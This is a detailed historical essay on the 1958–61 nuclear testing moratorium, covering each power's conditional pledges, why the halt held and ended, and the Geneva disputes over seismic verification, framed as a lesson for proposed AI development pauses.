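# Conditional nuclear testing moratoria, 1958–61 and 1985–87: how they held, why they ended, and what they imply for AI pauses

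## What is a nuclear test, and why did governments want to stop testing?

A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off to learn how a device performs or what the blast does to its surroundings. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 since the United States fired the first one in New Mexico in July 1945. Twice during the Cold War, a nuclear power stopped testing on condition that its rival stop too, with no treaty binding either side. Such a halt is usually called a moratorium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all halted from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The Soviet Union halted again from August 1985 until February 1987, but the United States kept testing. A government or company that offers to pause AI development if its rivals do the same is making the same kind of offer.

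### What designers learn from an explosion, and what they can do without one

A nuclear test measures yield, the energy of the explosion, given in kilotons or megatons of TNT. Designers calculate the yield beforehand, but in the 1950s the calculation could be badly wrong, so they had to fire the device to be sure. The planners of the American "Bravo" test of March 1954 expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) puts the forecast at 8 megatons.

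In March 1958 a secret American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe assessed what further tests could achieve. Its *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, found that by the end of the year American designers would be close to the practical limit for heavy warheads but far from it for light ones. Weight mattered because a missile can carry only a limited load. Polaris, the missile that the navy was developing for its submarines, needed a small warhead with a high yield, and so did any weapon meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The panel thought that a light thermonuclear warhead (one that uses fusion as well as fission) would probably need a test at a substantial fraction of its full yield, such as a quarter. More tests would also help designers use less fissionable material per bomb and build "clean" weapons,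 which produce less fallout. The United States also had gaps in its knowledge of the effects of nuclear explosions, especially those at great altitude and deep underground. Governments also test to confirm that a weapon works reliably, or that it will not go off in an accident.

Much weapons work needs no explosions. Without testing, physicists can still do calculations, laboratories can run experiments, factories can produce warheads of proven design, and engineers can improve the missiles that carry them. Some of this work makes up for the missing tests. Bethe's panel noted that the United States could already make smaller warheads than the ones it had tested if it was willing to use more fissionable material in each. Stopping production of that material was a separate proposal, which John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, discussed with advisers in April 1958. According to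 the record he enclosed with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), Washington had shelved the proposal because Britain depended on the same plants for nuclear electricity.

How a testing halt affects the weapons laboratories depends on how long their staff expect it to last. Bethe's panel predicted that the weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if they thought the halt was permanent. If they expect testing to resume, they can build up a backlog of ideas and untested designs. A halt that everyone expects to end therefore does the least damage to a weapons program and leaves it ready for a burst of tests afterward.

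The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had seen the danger in this four years earlier. In *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), they argued that Soviet theoretical work would continue during a halt until it approached the American level. Moscow could then break the agreement, run proof tests and eliminate the American lead. In October 1956, Eisenhower warned in his *Statement by the President Reviewing the Government's Policies and Actions* that if the United States stopped both holding tests and preparing for them, it might need up to two years to get ready after a rival resumed. Even with preparations under way, a test series in the Pacific took a year or more to organize.

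### Air, water, space and rock

The location of a nuclear explosion largely determines how much fallout it produces and how easily other countries can detect it. Most early tests took place in the atmosphere, with bombs placed on towers or barges, hung from balloons or dropped from aircraft. If the fireball touches the ground, it pulls up soil and debris, which become radioactive and come down as fallout. If the bomb explodes high enough that the fireball doesn't touch the surface, much less fallout lands nearby. An underwater test throws up radioactive water and steam and contaminates whatever is nearby. In a high-altitude test, a rocket carries the bomb to the upper atmosphere or beyond, so the explosion picks up no soil. In 1958, the methods for detecting such a test from a distance were still largely theoretical.

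A deep enough underground test keeps nearly all its radioactivity in the rock, although some tests have leaked. Underground tests are also the hardest to detect, because the shock can be mistaken for a small earthquake. The public was therefore alarmed mainly by tests that were fairly easy to detect, and hardly at all by those that could be hidden.

In the 1950s the underground test was a novelty. Of all the tests that the three powers held between 1951 and 1958, only 22 took place underground, all of them American. The proportions changed later: the United Nations counts about a quarter of all explosions from 1945 to 1996 as atmospheric. Yearly figures from the Arms Control Association give these totals for the period before the first moratorium:

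| | Tests to the end of 1957 | Tests in 1958 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 117 | 77 | 194 |
| Soviet Union | 49 | 34 | 83 |
| Britain | 16 | 5 | 21 |

Nearly two-fifths of the tests in the table took place in 1958, some of them rushed through before the halt began. The United States had tested more than twice as often as the Soviet Union, and this lead was a factor in every American argument about whether to stop.

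### From Bravo to 1958

Bravo made fallout an international issue. The Americans fired the device on a reef islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, so the fireball took up a mass of pulverized coral. Fallout came down on Rongelap, 110 miles away. The evacuation came two days later and eventually took in 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American personnel. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built and tested American weapons, later claimed that the islanders had left "immediately", but the National Security Archive points out the two-day delay.

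The commission might have kept most of this quiet, but a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the danger area the U.S. Navy had declared. Its 23 crewmen had no warning. They reached port on 14 March with radiation sickness, and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver ailment that the exposure may have aggravated.

On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, made the first public call for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a government summary, shows that Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, had already suggested a moratorium on high-yield tests to Eisenhower on 5 February, more than three weeks before Bravo. In early April Dulles also proposed that the government look into stopping hydrogen bomb tests.

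Eisenhower was tempted to accept a moratorium. At a meeting that May he complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought that accepting would put pressure on the Russians. Dulles, however, had begun to have doubts. Minutes of the National Security Council (1954) for 27 May record his worry that if Washington offered to stop only the larger tests, Moscow would propose a lower limit or a complete ban and win the propaganda advantage. He also doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions well enough to verify compliance with any limit. In June he recommended against a moratorium, and the council agreed.

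Pressure for a test ban nevertheless kept growing. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban to the UN Disarmament Commission as part of a larger disarmament plan, and in June 1957 it proposed a moratorium of two or three years. Adlai Stevenson campaigned for a test ban in the 1956 US presidential election. American public support for a ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957, and the chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

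Much of the concern was about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that gets into milk and then into children's bones. Eisenhower dismissed the danger in a 1956 statement, citing the National Academy of Sciences for the claim that exposure from all tests was a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources and medical X-rays. The Atomic Energy Commission also dismissed the danger in public, while its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food, according to Burr and Montford. They also cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The exposure and death estimates can both be right, because a dose that is tiny for each person can still kill thousands across a whole population.

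### Divided capitals

By early 1958 the argument in Washington was more about who would gain from a halt than about health. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that on 24 March he proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year end to American tests, to begin after the coming Pacific series, Hardtack. Intelligence officials expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days, and Dulles did not want the United States to look worse by comparison. Strauss opposed the proposal, as did Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the group dropped it. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* notes that a day later Strauss told the White House that Dulles had "swung around" to Strauss's view. That is Strauss's account of a telephone call, and within five weeks Dulles was again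 pressing for a halt. His support for one was not steady, and it came from concern for America's standing with its allies.

The Soviet halt came on 31 March. On 26 April, according to Dulles's record of the meeting, the two American camps debated a halt before his outside advisers. Strauss called testing a false issue, since the danger to humanity lay in nuclear war. He said a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads of up to four megatons and the missiles to deliver them, and the United States without a defense against them. Quarles accepted that American warheads were better but thought the two countries' needs differed too much for a halt to be an even trade. Bethe's panel had found that Soviet missiles could lift heavier warheads, which supported Quarles's view because the Soviet Union had less need of the light designs that only testing could perfect.

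James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from the same American lead. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which he chaired, questioned whether marginal improvements justified five more years of tests, and argued that a halt with inspections after Hardtack would benefit the United States on military grounds alone. Dulles asked whether refining the weapons further was worth the "moral isolation of the United States", and warned that Japan, Germany and Britain might drift away from it.

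The main disagreement was over whether a halt in testing would preserve the leading country's advantage. The scientists could point to a finding of Bethe's panel that, if testing continued, the Soviet Union would probably improve faster than the United States, because it was starting from behind, and would roughly catch up. A halt would therefore protect the American lead. The Joint Chiefs had warned in 1954 that the Soviet Union could instead use a halt to catch up through design work on paper, then break the agreement and resume testing. Which view is right depends on whether the trailing country keeps its word and whether anyone can tell if it doesn't. Bethe's panel, which included people from the laboratories, the armed services and the CIA, could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage.

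Officials and scientists in Moscow also disagreed about a test ban, though much less is known about their debate. Some in the Soviet weapons establishment opposed a ban. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the Soviet bomb program, urged Khrushchev in 1958 to stop testing altogether but failed to persuade him. Soviet scientists had found about as much strontium-90 in western Russia as there was in the eastern United States, though the political leadership seems to have worried about it less than the scientists did. State Department analysts quoted by Burr and Montford suspected that Moscow also wanted a ban because it would keep more countries from getting the bomb, at little sacrifice to the Soviet Union, and would help Moscow resist Chinese requests for weapons.

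The British government did not want to stop testing until it had finished the tests it had planned for 1958. It would give up later tests only if Congress changed the law so that the United States could share the results of American tests with Britain.

### Moratorium, treaty, conditional halt, matching

The American proposals of that spring show how much halts can differ. In March, Dulles drafted a statement in which Eisenhower would say that he did not intend to authorize more tests for two years. This was a proposal for a moratorium, a halt that rests on a government's statement, and Dulles liked that it lay within Washington's own discretion. The draft also mentioned a treaty, a signed agreement that legally binds its parties, as a separate, later aim, with inspection attached.

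In April Dulles proposed a different version to his advisers. The United States would announce that it was ready to stop testing for 12, 18 or 24 months, and would resume if an effective inspection system was not working by the end of that time. In a conditional halt like this, the government says in advance what must be true for the halt to continue. Dulles's condition was inspection, but more often the condition is that a rival also refrains from testing, as in Eisenhower's offer that August.

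A rival matches a halt when it responds by stopping the same activity. When Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests, he called on the United States and Britain to renounce theirs, according to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Neither matched the Soviet halt that spring, and Hardtack went ahead.

General Alfred Gruenther, one of Dulles's outside advisers, warned that under the April plan the United States would find it hard to resume testing once it had stopped, so the wording of the announcement would matter a great deal.

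## What did each government promise in 1958–61, and what held the halt together?

Instead of signing a treaty, the three powers each made public statements about their own tests, with different conditions and end dates. For much of the period, at least one of them had promised nothing. Whether the Soviet Union broke its word in 1961 therefore depends on the exact wording of a few announcements.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

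On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to all Soviet tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons. The decree had no end date, but it left the Soviet government free to act as its security required if other nuclear powers went on testing. Khrushchev repeated this reservation in his messages to Western leaders a few days later, according to Papers Past's *End of Nuclear Tests*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time.

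The United States was almost certain to trigger the Soviet exit clause, because it was about to begin the Hardtack series. Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that Moscow, having just finished an intense series of its own, had put the halt in bold headlines and the reservation in small type. The timing mattered because both countries tested in cycles, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of cooperation between rival powers. After each series the laboratories needed months to analyze the results and prepare the next one, so a halt that began then barely disrupted their work at first.

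Eisenhower told the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests to Hardtack, since he might announce a pause afterward. Khrushchev counted more than thirty American explosions in the Pacific between 28 April and 26 July. At the end of August he told *Pravda* that the American and British tests had released the Soviet Union from its obligation, and he cited the exit clause in the March decree. Arkadev (1958) circulated the interview at the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, ending its six-month halt on the terms it had announced at the start.

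### Eisenhower's offer of August 1958

On 21 August 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts in Geneva agreed that an international system could police a test ban. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower proposed treaty talks starting on 31 October. If the other nuclear powers accepted, the United States would hold off testing for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Britain made almost the same offer.

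After the first year, the United States would continue suspending its tests one year at a time as part of the treaty, on two conditions that it would review at the start of each year. The inspection system had to be in place and working, and the powers had to be making satisfactory progress toward "major and substantial arms control measures". The first year's suspension depended only on the talks and on Soviet restraint.

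When the halt began, the State Department and the British Foreign Office put their terms a little differently. According to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, they would keep the commitment as long as the Russians set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect and kept negotiating toward inspection. An undetected test would therefore not end the halt. No other condition would have been workable, since there were no inspectors.

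In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) interviewed many of those involved and found that the offer was a bargain within the administration. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing until a treaty came into force. The State Department wanted to stop when the talks opened, to satisfy public opinion and give the talks a better start. Officials considered halting only atmospheric tests but decided that the public would not understand. The one-year limit made the halt more acceptable to Defense and the commission, which also insisted on the link to wider arms control. The State Department reluctantly accepted that link. Nobody specified how much progress would be enough. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the administration couldn't agree on an answer and had too few staff to work one out.

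The start date also changed. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, written a few days before the announcement, the year was to begin on 1 October. Eisenhower tied it to the opening of the talks instead, which gave the laboratories another month.

Khrushchev accepted the talks and the date but not the terms. He told *Pravda* that a one-year suspension was meaningless because a year was just the time needed to prepare the next series of tests. Eisenhower had made much the same objection in April. Each leader thought the other was offering to stop when he had nothing to lose by stopping.

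### The rush to test

The offer left ten weeks before the deadline, and all three powers used that time to test. Britain began a new series on the day of the announcement and set off four bombs in the Pacific by 23 September. The United States held 37 tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, between 12 September and 30 October. CNA counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October. A fuller list, which includes a failed device and some very small shots, has 19, at least six of them with yields of a megaton or more.

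Even so, the American series was incomplete when the deadline came. Eisenhower was not sorry to see it end, and told Dulles that the laboratories had been doing "more testing than thinking". The rush of tests had also given the designers results to study, which made the first months of the halt easier for them.

### Two Soviet tests in November

The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and American and British testing stopped. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices, on 1 and 3 November. Both were 10-kiloton warheads that rockets carried to high altitude from a range in southern Russia.

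The two Soviet tests broke Eisenhower's condition but no Soviet promise, though Western accounts often treat them as violations. Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, called them a "flagrant breach of faith" in a speech to his parliament (*Nuclear Test*, 1961), and CNA calls them technical breaches of the moratorium agreement. But on the day the talks opened, Sobolev sent the United Nations a Soviet government statement that "emphatically" rejected the one-year suspension (*Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, 1958). In it Moscow claimed the right to match, one for one, every test that the United States and Britain had held since 31 March, and said it would stop only when all three signed a permanent ban. The Soviet Union did ignore a UN General Assembly resolution urging the three powers not to test during the talks, but that resolution was only a recommendation.

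The Soviet Union did not use the right it had claimed. It stopped testing on 3 November, after 21 explosions, although by its own count the United States alone had set off about fifty since March.

In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, Eisenhower replied that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. The United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being", and he understood that Britain would do the same. He added that the United States would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not shortly renounce testing too.

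Eisenhower could have called off the halt sooner. He had offered to halt testing "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", and the Soviet Union had been testing again since 30 September, a month before the American halt began. He chose to overlook this and, according to CNA, still hoped that the Russians would stop.

The moratorium took hold without a promise from either government. On 7 November 1958 the United States declared itself free to test, and the Soviet Union had never committed to stop, yet neither tested. Officials in Washington went back to treating the original one-year suspension as if it were still running, and planned for its end on 31 October 1959.

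### The promises of 1959

In August 1959 the Geneva talks were in recess until 12 October, which would leave less than three weeks before the one-year American suspension expired. On 26 August the United States extended its suspension to 31 December. TIME reported that Eisenhower had overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to do it, and that Britain extended its own halt to the same date. Menzies's chronology instead records a British commitment with no end date, under which Britain would not test as long as useful discussions continued at Geneva.

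The Soviet government answered on 28 August with the firmest promise anyone made in these years. Press' *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, carried the text from the Soviet news agency Tass. The Soviet Union set no end date and promised not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons". It would be free of this pledge only if they did.

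The communist press exploited the contrast with Washington's two-month extension. Peking Review's *A Test of Good Faith* (1959) dismissed the extension as a gesture and cited a *New York Times* report that the Atomic Energy Commission was quietly preparing to test again. In TIME's view, the United States now had to choose between testing first and taking the propaganda loss, or letting its suspension continue without the inspection it considered essential.

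Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (29 December 1959) that the moratorium would expire at the end of the month. The United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it in advance. Meanwhile, it would continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation".

| From | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
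|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | No promise | No promise | No tests, unless other nuclear powers continue |
| 31 October 1958 | No tests for a year, unless the Soviet Union tests | Same as the United States | No promise; claims the right to match Western tests |
| 7 November 1958 | Free to test; halt continues "for the time being" | Halt continues | No promise; no tests after 3 November |
| 28 August 1959 | No tests before the end of 1959 | No tests while useful talks continue | No tests, unless "the Western Powers" resume |
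| 1 January 1960 | Free to test, after public notice | No tests while useful talks continue | No tests, unless "the Western Powers" resume |

The phrase about laboratory experiments covered more than it seemed to. CNA notes that in October 1959 Eisenhower had approved a set of experiments for January in which the nuclear yield would be less than that of a pound of TNT. Historians are unsure whether the aim was to make weapons safer and more reliable or to study how a country could hide underground tests. None of the public statements had defined a "test", and by January the United States was committed only to giving notice, so it is hard to say that the experiments broke its commitment. CNA's judgment that they at least violated the spirit of the moratorium seems fair. The *New York Times* reported on them in 1987.

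### Why the halt outlived its term

The American suspension expired on 31 December 1959, but none of the three powers tested a nuclear weapon for another 20 months. Throughout that time, the United States was obliged only to give notice before starting a new test series.

Fear of blame was a major reason the halt held. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that Washington no longer expected an acceptable treaty. He said propaganda had "moved into the ascendency" and American tactics would aim to keep the Russians from blaming the failure on the United States. In June 1961, after a difficult summit with Khrushchev in Vienna, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. CNA quotes both remarks from the official record, and neither man had much reason to invent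 such an unflattering motive. There is less evidence of Soviet thinking. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1961 that Moscow had probably not tested in secret, because it would have considered the political damage from exposure too great.

Fear of blame can hold a halt together only while each side thinks it would be blamed for ending it. By the summer of 1961, officials in Washington were working on ways to avoid that blame. CNA quotes a memorandum of 8 June and attributes it to Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, but the document's official title names Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, as the author. The writer suggested offering Moscow a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, so that the "onus" would fall on the Russians if they turned it down and tested in the atmosphere. The writer also suggested that the United States, if it resumed testing, should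 neither admit nor deny its tests. That would have broken Eisenhower's promise to announce a resumption beforehand, the only promise about testing that still bound the United States.

The talks also kept the halt going, because a government that tested while a treaty still seemed possible would be wrecking that chance. In April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that the talks "must not be permitted completely to fail", in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959), and offered to begin with a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev refused, but the delegates went on meeting, and by December 1960 they had agreed on a preamble and 17 articles of a treaty. The main obstacle was inspection. The situation suited Moscow, as TIME pointed out in September 1961, because the Soviet Union needed no treaty if it could prevent Western tests simply by staying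 at the table. Dillon had worried about the same thing in October 1959, when he said that if the talks dragged on past December without a decisive step, the Soviet Union would in practice enjoy an uncontrolled halt.

In March 1960 a treaty looked close, and the two sides discussed a separate moratorium on small underground tests, which no one could reliably detect. Eisenhower's agreement to a temporary one was only an offer, as Menzies's chronology shows, though CNA describes it as another extension of the existing halt. Washington and London would not begin the new moratorium until the powers had settled the rest of the treaty, which they never did.

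A less visible reason the halt held was the time needed to prepare new tests. After the August 1958 announcement, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy ordered preparations for a limited series in February 1960 or later and a large overseas series by mid-1960. By the summer of 1959, he had to decide whether to commit $30–40 million before the end of October to keep the large series on schedule. He wrote in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that he would hold back until the outcome of the talks was clearer. Modest preparations would continue for underground tests in spring 1960, but the overseas series would slip to spring 1961. This delay left the government less able to end the halt.

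In the United States, pressure to resume testing came from several sources. In the autumn of 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called on television for a return to testing, perhaps underground to avoid fallout. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Democrat, wanted to extend the halt for another year. TIME reported that the moratorium was delaying a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile, and that the administration planned to move quietly toward underground tests in 1960. Officials had rejected a "big bang" at the end of the year as "overly flamboyant". The planned underground tests did not take place either. Burr and Montford write that the Pentagon constantly pressed for resumption, against the State Department, which was willing to accept imperfect inspection.

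In March 1960, as a candidate, Kennedy wrote to Eisenhower that he would carry out in good faith any moratorium Eisenhower extended past the end of his term. Two days after Kennedy won the election, Robert Wilson of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a speech calling for an early return to underground testing. Kennedy instead gave the talks another try. His advisers' case for testing grew stronger during the spring, but it rested more on what the Soviet Union might be doing than on what the United States would learn. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote in May 1961 that the main military argument was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. In July the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to resume testing.

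No one can know whether Kennedy would have kept to the halt through 1962. He and Eisenhower both resisted resuming tests, but by the summer of 1961 Kennedy's resistance was weakening, and the Soviet Union resumed testing before he had given in.

### The French tests

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, and tested again on 1 April and 27 December 1960 and on 25 April 1961. The Soviet pledge of August 1959 depended on "the Western Powers" not resuming tests. France was a member of NATO and, in ordinary speech, a Western power, so its tests raised the question of whether the pledge still bound Moscow.

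There is a case that they did. Elsewhere in the August statement the Soviet government referred to "the American and British Governments", so it could have done the same in the pledge if it had meant only those two. It would also be odd to read the pledge as letting one alliance keep developing weapons through a single member while the other side stopped. Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, claimed that the United States and Britain encouraged the French tests and received the results, which both Western delegates denied. But the United States had at least declined to oppose the tests. It voted against a 1959 General Assembly resolution calling on France not to test, according to a *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959). In case a reporter asked whether Eisenhower would now press France to comply, the paper included a draft answer that turned to the Geneva talks instead.

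The wording nevertheless suggests the opposite. France had never tested before 1960, so it could not "resume". In his *Pravda* interview of August 1958, Khrushchev had repeatedly used "the Western Powers" to mean the United States and Britain, the two governments whose offers he was discussing. The Soviet government could have written a broader condition, as it had in its decree of March 1958, which covered any power that possessed nuclear weapons. France's plans were publicly known when Moscow made its pledge, and *Peking Review* mentioned them a week and a half later. France had also never accepted the halt. Its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had told Eisenhower the day before the American offer that France opposed a stand-alone test ban.

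The strongest evidence is what Moscow did after the tests. It did not declare itself free of the pledge when France held its first test in February 1960, and five weeks later it made a new proposal for a treaty. According to Menzies, the Soviet delegation in Geneva did not bring up the French tests until 21 March 1961, after France had held three, and then said only that they would have a "negative" effect on the conference. Moscow Radio and *Izvestia* criticized the fourth French test that April, but Press' *A-Test by France* (1961) noted that the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention it. Observers there guessed that Moscow wanted to spare Charles de Gaulle, the French president, during the crisis in Algeria.

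The Soviet Union first clearly threatened to resume testing on 15 May 1961, when Tsarapkin said it might be obliged to do so if France or any other NATO country continued to test (Press, *Test Ban Talks*, 1961). The Soviet government would not have needed to warn about future tests if it had thought itself already released from its pledge. France did not test again before the Soviet Union resumed.

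### Did the Soviet Union break its promise in 1961?

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so about two days later. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, the United States knew of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels and replied about two hours after the broadcast. The White House (1961) said Moscow had acted in "utter disregard" of mankind's desire for a slower arms race.

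In the American view, the Soviet Union broke its promise by testing first. Moscow had pledged in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did so first, and neither the United States nor Britain had tested since 1958. Menzies made the same argument to his parliament, citing the 1959 pledge. He took the speed of the new series, four explosions in six days, as proof that Moscow had been preparing for a long time while it talked.

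The Soviet government instead said that the policy of the leading NATO powers had compelled it to test, citing the French explosions and the rearmament of West Germany. Its reasons for testing in 1961 went well beyond these, but only the French tests had any bearing on its pledge. They are a weak excuse, given the pledge's wording and the Soviet Union's own behavior in 1960. Some of the people who had protested most against the French tests did not accept it at the time. Lawrence Borha, a Nigerian trade union leader, told TIME that Moscow had professed solidarity with Africans against the Sahara tests and had now made nonsense of its claim to be working for peace.

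A better defense starts from Eisenhower's announcement in December 1959 that the moratorium was over and the United States was free to test whenever it liked. On this view, there was no longer a shared commitment to break, and it would be unfair to hold one side to a promise that the other had declined to match. Moreover, by July 1961 the American defense secretary wanted to start preparing for tests.

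This is a good argument against saying that the Soviet Union broke an *agreement*, because there wasn't one. Accounts in which Moscow "violated the moratorium" make the arrangement sound more mutual than it was. The argument is a weaker defense against the charge that Moscow broke its own pledge. That pledge depended on whether the Western powers tested and did not require them to promise not to. Moscow made it two days after the Americans extended their own halt by only two months, so it knew how little it was getting in return. Under the pledge's terms, Moscow had to wait for a Western test, or at least withdraw the pledge before preparing a series. It gave two days' notice, which it had not promised, but only Eisenhower had made notice a condition for testing again.

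Judging by the texts, the Soviet Union broke a unilateral promise when it resumed testing in 1961, but not an agreement. Its tests in November 1958 broke neither. The United States kept its one remaining promise, which was to announce any resumption of testing in advance. Kennedy announced on 5 September 1961 that he had ordered underground tests, and the first took place ten days later.

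## Why could the three powers not agree on how to check the halt?

No foreign inspector visited a test site during the halt. Each government watched the others from outside with its own seismometers, aircraft and radio receivers, a form of monitoring later known in treaties as national technical means. The Geneva talks dealt instead with an international network to police a permanent ban. Scientists from both sides had designed one in seven weeks in the summer of 1958. Diplomats then argued for three years over how it should work, mainly because nobody could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

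### The network that the scientists designed

When the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, the two sides already disagreed about its purpose. That April, Eisenhower had called technical studies the "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical arguments, reports that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow. The Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible. Moscow sent a senior diplomat, Tsarapkin, along with its scientists, while the State Department sent three junior observers.

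The experts studied four ways to detect a nuclear explosion. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA's in-house journal, sets out what they thought each could do:

- **Air sampling.** An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris. Ground posts could pick up the debris of a one-kiloton explosion, but only 5 to 20 days later and with a poor idea of where it came from. Aircraft could collect a better sample within two to five days if someone knew roughly where to send them.
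- **Acoustic detection.** The blast sends out a pressure wave, which instruments can record from one-kiloton explosions up to an altitude of at least 30 kilometers. In the ocean, even small explosions carry 10,000 kilometers. Meteors and volcanoes occasionally produce similar signals.
- **Electromagnetic detection.** Gamma rays from an explosion at or above the surface create a radio pulse. It travels a long way, but beyond 1,000 kilometers it is hard to distinguish from lightning.
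- **Seismic detection.** The explosion shakes the ground. If a test is deep enough to keep its debris in the rock, this is the only signal that reaches a distant station.

Explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, and in 1958 the experts accepted only one way of telling them apart. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every seismic station should first move up, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. The Western scientists wanted clear signals from at least five stations to apply this test.

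They calculated that a network able to identify one-kiloton explosions would need about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The two sides settled on a network designed for five-kiloton explosions, with 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. Richards and Zavales credit this plan to William Penney, the head of the British delegation. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 of the posts, each with 30 or more staff.

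The experts concluded that a network of about 170 posts would detect a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere and would be 90 percent effective for underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The 90 percent figure meant that the network could identify 90 percent of earthquakes of that size as earthquakes. Any underground test would be among the remaining events, but the network could not prove that one of them was a nuclear explosion. The Soviet scientists expected about 20 unidentified events a year and the Americans about 100.

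To settle these cases, a team would have to visit the site and search for fresh tunnels, excavations and signs of heavy traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviet delegation accepted inspection in principle and agreed that Soviet aircraft could carry foreign observers on sampling flights over Soviet territory. Scoville thought these were real political concessions. But the experts did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide when a team could visit.

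### Why the Americans changed their numbers

The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957. These data had already caused confusion. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instruments more than 250 miles away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to about 2,300 miles, based on a doubtful record from Alaska.

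The Hardtack II series in the autumn of 1958 included eight underground explosions, but only two were useful for judging the network: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. From these, American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's seismic magnitude because the stations nearest to it had recorded unusually strong signals. They lowered the figure from 4.25 to 4.06. Each whole unit of magnitude stands for a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the ground signal. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, even a slight reduction in the magnitude expected from a given explosion greatly increases the number of earthquakes that resemble it. The direction of the ground's first movement had also proved harder to read than the experts had assumed.

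On 5 January 1959 the American delegate in Geneva, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the network would reach its 90 percent standard only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, rather than the 20 to 100 previously estimated. He estimated that 100 to 500 of them would occur in the Soviet Union and China.

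The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the new data and insisted that the experts' report was the only technical basis for the talks. Dulles had told Eisenhower that the reversal would look to Moscow like a breach of faith, according to the record that Burr and Montford reproduce.

Killian, the president's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to see whether better equipment could restore the network's lost capability. In March 1959 the panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. It also found that unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. These changes would have more than made up for the loss, but they required many more instruments on Soviet soil. The panel also persuaded the government to pay for research, and American spending on seismology, about $0.7 million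 a year until then, rose many times over.

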